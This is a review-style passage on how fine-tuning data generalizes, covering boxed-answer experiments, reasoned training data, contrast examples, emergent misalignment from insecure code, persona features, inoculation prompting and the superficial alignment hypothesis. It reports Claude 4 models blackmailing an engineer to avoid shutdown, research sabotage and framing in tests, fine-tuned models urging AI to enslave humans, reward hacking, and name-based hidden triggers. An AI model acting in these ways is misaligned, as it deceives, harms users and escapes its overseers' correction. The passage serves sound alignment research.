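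In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary mathematics problems with worked solutions, each ending with the final answer in a box (a formatting command common in mathematical text). These examples fit both the rule "box the answers to mathematics problems" and the broader rule "box every answer". The researchers treated the broader rule as the intended one. It stood in for habits that developers want everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always saying which company it represents.

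They then asked the models about gifts, food, facts, technical problems and other non-mathematical topics. In other versions of the training set, they added one fixed sentence to the start of every solution and left the rest unchanged. The table shows how often the models boxed their answers to the non-mathematical questions.

| Sentence before each training solution | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
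|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other unrelated sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

With examples alone, the model mostly followed the narrower rule. That rule would suit ordinary use better, since few people want gift advice in a box. The model probably followed it because of where boxes appear in pretraining text.

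Stating the rule nearly eliminated the ambiguity. In the third row, the boxed answer added nothing to the loss, so training directly pushed up only the statement and the worked solution. This suggests that the statement itself led to the boxing. The model could already box an answer, and once it had written that it always does so, a box was the likely continuation. In support of this account, De la Fuente and Conmy found that supplying the statement at the start of an answer also made boxing more likely. The statement doesn't have to come first. When they trained a related model on versions with the statement anywhere in the first five sentences, it boxed 95.6% of its non-mathematical answers.

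The effect of the unrelated sentences is harder to explain. "This is one question from a larger set of problems" doesn't mention boxes, but it raised boxing from 10.3% to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy say they have no explanation, though they note that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem that needs a formatted answer.

Another possibility is that the sentence became a cue for boxing the answer. In training, a box always followed it, so the rule "box the answer after this sentence" also fits the examples. If the model learned to open all its answers with the sentence, it would also box answers outside mathematics. Models do learn such cues. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies opening words, such as "Alright", that prompt a pretrained model to reason. Replacing "Alright" with "Duck" throughout the training text made "Duck"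 work nearly as well. When the training text instead put "Alright" before short answers, the word worked worse than no cue.

Text can also help for reasons other than its meaning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps. *Position* (2025) suggests that such steps may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit. But consistency can't fully explain the boxes, because the other unrelated sentences were just as consistent and raised boxing only to between 21.5% and 24.7%.

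### Training on reasons

The boxing statement gives a rule, not a reason for one. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a model to give weight to animal suffering, using 2,500 answers to practical questions. In one version, the answers gave reasons that concerned the animals. In a "stripped" version, they gave the same advice for purely practical reasons. For example, both versions recommend moving a harmless spider outside rather than killing it, the first because the spider may be able to suffer and the second because this avoids a mess.

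The advice alone fits both a rule about suffering and a rule about convenience, but the explanation favours the rule about suffering. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on answers with explanations showed more concern for animals than the model trained on answers with the explanations removed. It still gave normal answers about code and science. However, the judge scored expressions of concern, which the second model's training answers deliberately left out. The result shows that the first model learned to give such reasons in new cases, but it is weaker evidence that the model would recommend different actions.

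In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

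They then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant still behaved well but discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

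A set of only 3 million tokens worked equally well, although the AI faced no dilemma in it. Instead, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave reasoned advice. The model trained on this set also did better on a broad automated audit than models trained on scenarios close to the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on near-copies of the tests seems to have taught something closer to "don't fall for this kind of trap" than "act ethically". Giving the AI a name other than Claude also made Claude Sonnet 4 behave worse in one scenario.

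Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence of which rule Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 learned, because both had trained on similar scenarios. Later models had not trained on such scenarios, but Anthropic had also changed many other parts of their training.

The experiments also don't fully separate the effect of reasons from that of other improvements. For the advice set, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, but rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasoning behind it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

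### Contrasting examples

Developers can also narrow the choice of rule by adding examples that fit one rule and contradict another. Such contrasts can have surprisingly large effects, including unwanted ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples with little effect by themselves could give a model a new trait once the researchers added ordinary examples without that trait.

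In the training examples for one experiment, a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an outdated name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had shown that training on such names can make a model write like someone from the nineteenth century on unrelated subjects. After training on 600 of these examples alone, the models used this persona in at most 10% of their answers to general questions from Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name still in use. The share for Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b-it, but the share for users with other names stayed low. The judge that identified the persona was lenient, so the figures may be too high, but this can't explain the contrast between Michael and other users.

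An experiment with handwritten digits shows the same effect without a language model or a persona. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all mislabelled as 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Either the patch or the shapes of the digits could explain the label 7. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%, because these images ruled out the shapes as the explanation. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the larger amount of data didn't cause the increase.

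### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. In the bird experiment, one feature is the task, a request for a bird, and the other is the cue, the name Michael. Let $t$ be the part of the trait that the fitted model attributes to the task and $g$ the part it attributes to the cue. If the full trait counts as 1, and random noise is left out, training minimises

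$$n_p(1 - t - g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The $n_p$ examples with the trait contain both the task and the cue, so the first term is smallest when $t + g = 1$. The $n_c$ contrasting examples contain the task but neither the cue nor the trait, so the second term is smallest when $t = 0$. $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the task in the contrasting examples matches the task in the examples with the trait. The last two terms penalise changes from the original model.

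Clarke and colleagues set the penalty $c$ on the cue much higher than the penalty $a$ on the task, using $c = 1{,}500$ and $a = 50$ for illustration. They assume that the network represents a name much more weakly than it represents the kind of request, so its weights must change more for the name to have the same effect. The table shows the solution for 3,000 examples with the trait and perfectly matching contrasts ($q = 1$).

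| Contrasting examples | Attributed to the task ($t$) | Attributed to the cue ($g$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.61 |

Without contrasting examples, any split between task and cue that adds up to 1 fits the data, so the penalty determines the split. Attributing the trait to the cue incurs thirty times the penalty of attributing it to the task, so the model attributes nearly all of it to the task. Once contrasting examples are added, that attribution fits the data poorly, because each one contains the task without the trait. A general question from Michael contains the cue but not the task, so only $g$ affects the answer. The trait can therefore be almost invisible in conversation before the contrasting examples are added and obvious afterwards.

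The general solution for the cue is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

If the contrasts are unrelated to the task, $q$ is zero and $g$ stays at 0.03 no matter how many there are. The bird experiment fits this pattern. Modern names for the same species had the strongest effect, names of different species had a weaker one, and general instructions had none.

Measurements of the network's hidden vectors are also consistent with the explanation. In a version of the experiment where the trait was answering in German, Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved these vectors in the direction associated with German. Without contrasts, the shift was 100 for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. Neither shift was large enough to change the language of the answers. With contrasts, the shift was 600 for Michael and about 30 for the others. They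 made these measurements in only two models.

The regression doesn't explain some results. It predicts almost no effect without contrasts, however many examples there are, but a large enough set without contrasts still taught Gemma the German trait. It also leaves out the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the weights. With AdamW, the usual choice, the bird examples tied the persona to Michael. With plain gradient steps, the persona appeared in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to others. Those runs may have trained too little. If that isn't the reason, the rule a model learns depends on the training procedure as well as on its representations, and the argument from underspecification doesn't account for the procedure.

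### Can better examples fix the problem?

Underspecification may be a fault of the data that developers can correct with better contrasts and stated reasons. In one of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, replacing just 10 of 10,000 examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule was enough to make the public RoBERTa follow grammar. Models with less pretraining needed ten times as many. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models trained on puzzles with fixed instructions performed poorly when the instructions changed. Varying the instructions during training largely solved this without harming performance on the original instructions.

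But a contrast excludes only the rules it contradicts, so developers have to know or guess which wrong rule the model might learn. In the refusal example, they could add harmless requests that contain violent words. If the harmful requests also came from one source and shared a template, the rule "decline requests in this template" would still fit the examples. The bird experiment suggests that the added requests could even strengthen this rule, because they show the model ordinary requests without the template. This is an inference from other behaviours, as Clarke and colleagues did not train models to refuse.

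Contrasts can also teach too broad a rule. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines training meant to stop a model from following misleading hints about the answer to a question. The training worked, but the models learned to ignore hints in general instead of judging which ones were correct. At every learning rate tested, their use of correct hints fell at least as much as their use of misleading ones.

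When examples include reasons, developers don't need to list every wrong rule in advance. The advice set improved behaviour in scenarios quite unlike its own, which no list of contrasts in these experiments achieved. But the model also learns to produce the reasons as text, and the unrelated sentences in the boxing experiment show that text can change behaviour without stating the rule. To find out whether a reason works through its meaning, developers need controls such as the stripped answers, and they should score those controls on the model's actions as well as its statements.

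Better data may also fail to help if it is added only during fine-tuning. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statement linking a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, then supplied the missing links during fine-tuning. In all 25 runs, the model failed to join its map of the Americas to its map of the other cities well enough to generalise across them. Matching the hidden vectors to those of a model pretrained on statements that mixed the two groups improved generalisation, even though the fine-tuning questions still never mixed them.

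## How narrow training data changes behaviour in unrelated areas

Examples of a narrow task can teach a model a much broader rule. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on computer code with security flaws, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

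### The insecure-code experiment

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on insecure code. The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, and each answer had a security flaw that it didn't warn the user about. After this training, the models wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. According to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, GPT-4o gave troubling answers about 20% of the time when the question wasn't about code.

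Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither set had the same effect. The educational set still taught the models to write insecure code, so that skill can't be the whole cause. The difference lies in what the answer implies about its author. Someone who writes a vulnerable program for a teacher who asked for one is helping honestly, but someone who gives the same program to an unsuspecting user is sabotaging them.

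The effect also occurs with data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

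Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. Their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

A training set can cause misalignment even if only some of its answers are bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, although code required 75%. Answers written by people can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some.

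### Why a persona may be easier to change than a single habit

The leading explanation starts with pretraining. Web text comes from many kinds of writers, and a model predicts the text better if it represents what kind of person wrote it. Text by a swindler, for example, tends to combine bad financial advice with lies and contempt for the reader. A persona is a set of traits like these that a model has learned to produce together.

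Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could lower the loss by strengthening a persona that gives bad advice about everything. It could also do so by teaching the model to give bad advice only about medicine. Both outcomes fit the examples, which are all about medicine, so the examples don't determine which one the model learns (the underspecification problem).

A simple calculation shows why training would favour the persona. Suppose the logit of a bad medical answer depends on two adjustable numbers, the strength $s$ of the persona and the strength $n$ of the narrow exception:

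$$z = a\,s + b\,n$$

A gradient step changes $s$ and $n$ in proportion to their effects on the logit, $a$ and $b$, so their contributions to the change in the logit are proportional to $a^2$ and $b^2$. If pretraining has already connected the persona to many kinds of answer, its effect might be three times as large as that of the medical exception ($a = 3$ and $b = 1$). The persona then accounts for nine tenths of the change. The medical exception has no effect on a question about money, but if the persona works as strongly there, the logit of a bad answer still rises nine tenths as much as on a medical question.

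Real networks are far more complicated, but some evidence supports the premise. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. *Follow the Gradient* summarises similar findings that models trained on different bad data converge on a shared internal direction, and that the broad solution has a lower loss than the narrow one.

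Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly better aligned elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

### Features that control the behaviour

Wang and colleagues searched for personas in GPT-4o's hidden vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a collection of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. Then they added each feature to the original model's hidden vectors while the model wrote its answers, a technique called steering.

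Ten features had a particularly strong influence on misalignment. One of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added, and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

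Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. They gave it no such answers to imitate, but it also became misaligned. Since a reward score contains far less information than a written answer, they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

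Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that weight updates from different harmful datasets point in similar directions, and that a model with weights midway between those of two such fine-tuned models is still harmful.

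The steering results show that these features can cause misalignment, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through one of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, different datasets activated different combinations of features, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

### Rival explanations and mixed results

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning undoes the controls OpenAI added to GPT-4o after pretraining, and that the model goes back to predicting web text rather than acquiring an evil character. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues report a finding that fits this view. Training models to stop refusing requests in narrow areas such as cybersecurity could also cause misalignment in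 other areas.

Lost inhibitions probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training, and so had few inhibitions to lose. Before the new training, it scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues found that the questions on which misaligned models did badly correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with those on which pretrained models did badly.

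If a persona is what spreads, examples that display it openly should have a stronger effect. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* by training Llama and Qwen models on ordinary questions about health, careers and cars, answered as an evil character would. These models became far more misaligned than models trained on the wrong advice from the OpenAI study. The wrong advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test but produced almost no misalignment. The result supports the persona explanation but also shows that wrong advice alone doesn't reliably evoke a bad persona.

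*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts are structured like the training prompts and leave room for a coherent harmful answer.

The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the training subject. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

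$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is half of the possible increase, so it scores 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Ministral's score may partly reflect general damage, because the model also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may come from its unusual design, since the training method left part of most layers unchanged.

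On the eight questions most often used to detect emergent misalignment, the models trained on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. This could fit a mixture of several personas, but it is hard to explain with a single evil persona that training turns up or down.

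The evidence that models recover quickly from misalignment is also weaker than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced the misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

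### A line between the training domain and other domains

Researchers can measure how far a behaviour spreads even without a settled explanation. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. Some training sets contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with stairs and skip protective gear. Others contained sycophantic agreement with mistaken beliefs about law or medicine.

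The researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in its training domain and in others, such as cooking or DIY. They repeated this with different learning rates, dataset sizes, numbers of passes through the data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in the other domain, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 16% into −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 97% to 99% is a larger step than from 50% to 52%. A relation is probit-linear if it becomes a straight line when both percentages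 are converted this way.

For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to DIY, the slope was between about 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. Suppose the slope is 0.6, and a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time gives unsafe DIY advice 20% of the time. Those two percentages are invented, and the other rows of the table follow from them and the slope.

| Unsafe medical answers | Probit | Probit for DIY | Unsafe DIY answers |
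|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.44 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.84 | 20% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.24 | 40% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.36 | 64% |

Ordinary training settings mostly move a model along such a line without changing the line itself. A lower learning rate or a shorter run weakens the behaviour in both domains. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. In the larger Qwen model, varying either one changed the slope by at most 0.13. In the example, a developer who used any of these settings to get the behaviour in 84% of medical answers would therefore also get it in about 40% of DIY answers. Reducing the DIY rate to 7% would also reduce the medical rate to 16%.

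This pattern is an empirical observation and does not always hold. In 14 pairs of domains, one line accounted for about 90% or more of the variation across all five models. Predictions for a new model were less accurate. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a typical error of about ten percentage points. One exception was unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, where OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16 and the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

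### Training only three layers

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope for unsafe advice by training only three consecutive layers of the network. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Suppose both models start with 16% unsafe answers in medicine and 5% in DIY. Raising the medical rate to 84% would then raise the DIY rate to 35% in the model with its first three layers trained, but only to 18% in the other.

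Lines can differ in height as well as slope, so the researchers also compared 302 pairs of runs with nearly equal rates of the behaviour in the training domain. Training the last layers gave a lower rate in other domains in 63% of comparisons, but the median difference was only two percentage points. When both runs had learned the behaviour well enough to show it in at least half of their answers in the training domain, the last-layer run had a lower rate elsewhere in 94% of comparisons, by a median of 28 points.

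The method doesn't work for every behaviour. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers the researchers trained. Restricting which layers are trained can also limit useful learning. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, skill gained in the later layers carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages. They didn't test refusals, so it is unclear whether a habit of refusing would spread more like unsafe advice or more like sycophancy.

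"Unsafe" also has a milder meaning here than in the original experiment. The main judge counted any dangerous advice as unsafe and marked 25.4% of a large sample of medical and DIY answers that way. Under the criteria from Betley and colleagues' study, only 4.3% of the same answers were unsafe. The first layers still had a steeper slope than the last under those criteria, but the evidence mainly concerns bad advice spreading to other practical subjects, not hostility towards humanity.

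Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters. Steering in the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers. If the later layers simply had less access to the unsafe persona, steering should have shown the same steady decline with depth.

### Forecasting side effects before training

A developer can use the probit line only after training some models and measuring them. Predicting side effects from the data would take less work and be safer. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent case in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after release.

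People are poor at spotting such effects. Ye and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers 64 datasets with side effects that ranged from fairly predictable to very surprising. The researchers identified a resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

A harder test gave much worse results. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a particular failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Most frontier models did little better than chance when asked directly. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. It is probably easier to recognise which behaviour a dataset encourages than to predict whether the effect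 will be significant in a given model.

Chen and colleagues made better forecasts by splitting the task into parts. One language model reads the dataset and writes a report, and another scores how coherently the data encourage the failure being forecast and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model shows it before fine-tuning.

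Given a random case where the failure appeared and another where it didn't, this system assigned the first a higher probability of failure about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best frontier model. Its forecasts relied almost entirely on how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, which fits the persona explanation. But the benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions. Removing the examples that the system flagged improved results on those questions in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

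Other forecasts use a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Comparing training examples with such a vector can reveal risky ones that text filters miss. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the hidden vectors for a whole dataset and add the result to the model before fine-tuning, as it answers test questions. They estimate that this takes about 20% of the computation needed for fine-tuning.

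This often predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Researchers tested datasets that encouraged a preference for pandas, Ronald Reagan or New York City without mentioning them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
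| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

For New York, even the direction was wrong. The method also forecast about 45% unsafe answers for both secure and insecure code. After training, the secure-code model was slightly less safe than the insecure-code model, so there was no emergent misalignment to detect in this case. Wang, Xu and colleagues reported the best result from a range of injection strengths, and a developer might not know in advance which strength to use.

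### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Developers sometimes want to keep flawed examples because they also teach something useful. With inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when the model is in use. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the training program picks one of three such instructions at random for each example and puts it before the user's first message. The educational examples in the original insecure-code experiment worked similarly, because the user asked for the flaw.

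In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with the standing instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the model did not show emergent misalignment.

One explanation is that the push on a rewarded token equals one minus its probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a flawed piece of code from 0.1 to 0.8, the push on it falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so training changes the model less. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found in a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, that instructions tend to work better if they strongly elicit the trait before training. In one experiment, the training process favoured answers that were both playful and brief, and the instruction asked for brevity. The model became almost as playful as it did without the instruction, but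 hardly any briefer. In some other cases, training with the instruction made the trait rarer than before.

Part of the benefit may come from the model learning to treat the instruction as a cue. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that simple system prompts during training can limit the spread of bad behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Riché and Warncke that attributes some of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training. The model may then connect the bad behaviour to that prompt, much as the models in the bird-name experiment connected a persona to a user called Michael.

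The behaviour can therefore remain in the model and return under similar prompts, and a test that uses only ordinary prompts would miss it. When Tan and colleagues told their inoculated model "You are evil", it became misaligned again. Even "You write insecure code" brought back some of the misalignment.

Inoculation also depends on finding an instruction that elicits the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to do this in experiments on emergent misalignment, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that in reinforcement learning, inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring.

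The instruction can suppress wanted traits as well, or make them appear only under certain prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this by training on a small set of clean examples with ordinary prompts and adding the instruction only to the mixed examples. This preserved more of the wanted traits, and a narrower range of prompts brought the unwanted behaviour back.

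## Whether fine-tuning teaches behaviour or brings out what is already there

Ordinary fine-tuning may also work by strengthening a persona that the pretrained model could already imitate, that of a helpful assistant. If so, a small dataset could change the model's whole manner, and the model might keep a habit even if the examples of it were removed from the dataset.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

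Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here only means training a model to answer users well. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. A pretrained model can already write in many styles and formats, including those of a helpful assistant.
3. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which of these to use with users.
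4. Choosing an existing style takes far less information than learning a new ability.
5. A fairly small set of examples is therefore enough.

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion depends on the claims about existing styles and about information, though they leave both implicit. If the first premise is right and abilities come from pretraining, the surest way to keep a model from having a dangerous ability is to filter the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

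### Eighty examples, then a thousand

The early evidence came from studies that changed a model's behaviour with very little data. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes an attempt to change how GPT-3 answered questions on eight sensitive subjects. On health, for example, the model was supposed to avoid diagnosing illnesses or prescribing treatment. The dataset had 80 question-and-answer samples of 40 to 340 words each. It took up about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data.

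OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights on these 80 samples, and fine-tuned a control group on other text of similar size and writing style. Human raters scored the answers to 40 prompts from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 samples scored highest, and the method worked better in larger models.

The control group makes it unlikely that writing style alone explains the improvement. The stronger effect in larger models fits the hypothesis, since they have usually learned more during pretraining for fine-tuning to bring out. But larger models may also learn new things from fewer examples, which would give the same result. OpenAI also revised the dataset in response to its evaluations, and the test prompts covered the same eight subjects as the samples, so the study provides little evidence about other behaviour.

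Zhou and colleagues trained a general assistant by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the demonstrations came from online forums and guides, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They varied the prompts as much as possible but kept the answers in one consistent style.

People then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations from the public Alpaca set. In experiments with a smaller model, training on more varied prompts and better answers helped, but adding more examples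 of the same kind didn't.

Still, GPT-4 won the other 57% of its comparisons. Also, readers who pick the better of two answers are largely judging style, which is what a small dataset should change if the hypothesis is right.

LIMA did less well at recognising harmful requests. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples partly or fully declined a request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. With so few examples, the model could learn how to word a refusal more easily than it could learn when to refuse.

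### How much information a task needs

According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) objected that more fine-tuning data often keeps improving results, which shouldn't happen if a few examples bring out everything the model knows. The paper also discusses Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that retraining only a model's output layer wasn't enough for mathematical reasoning and concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial.

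Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "superficial". The paper replaces the word with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

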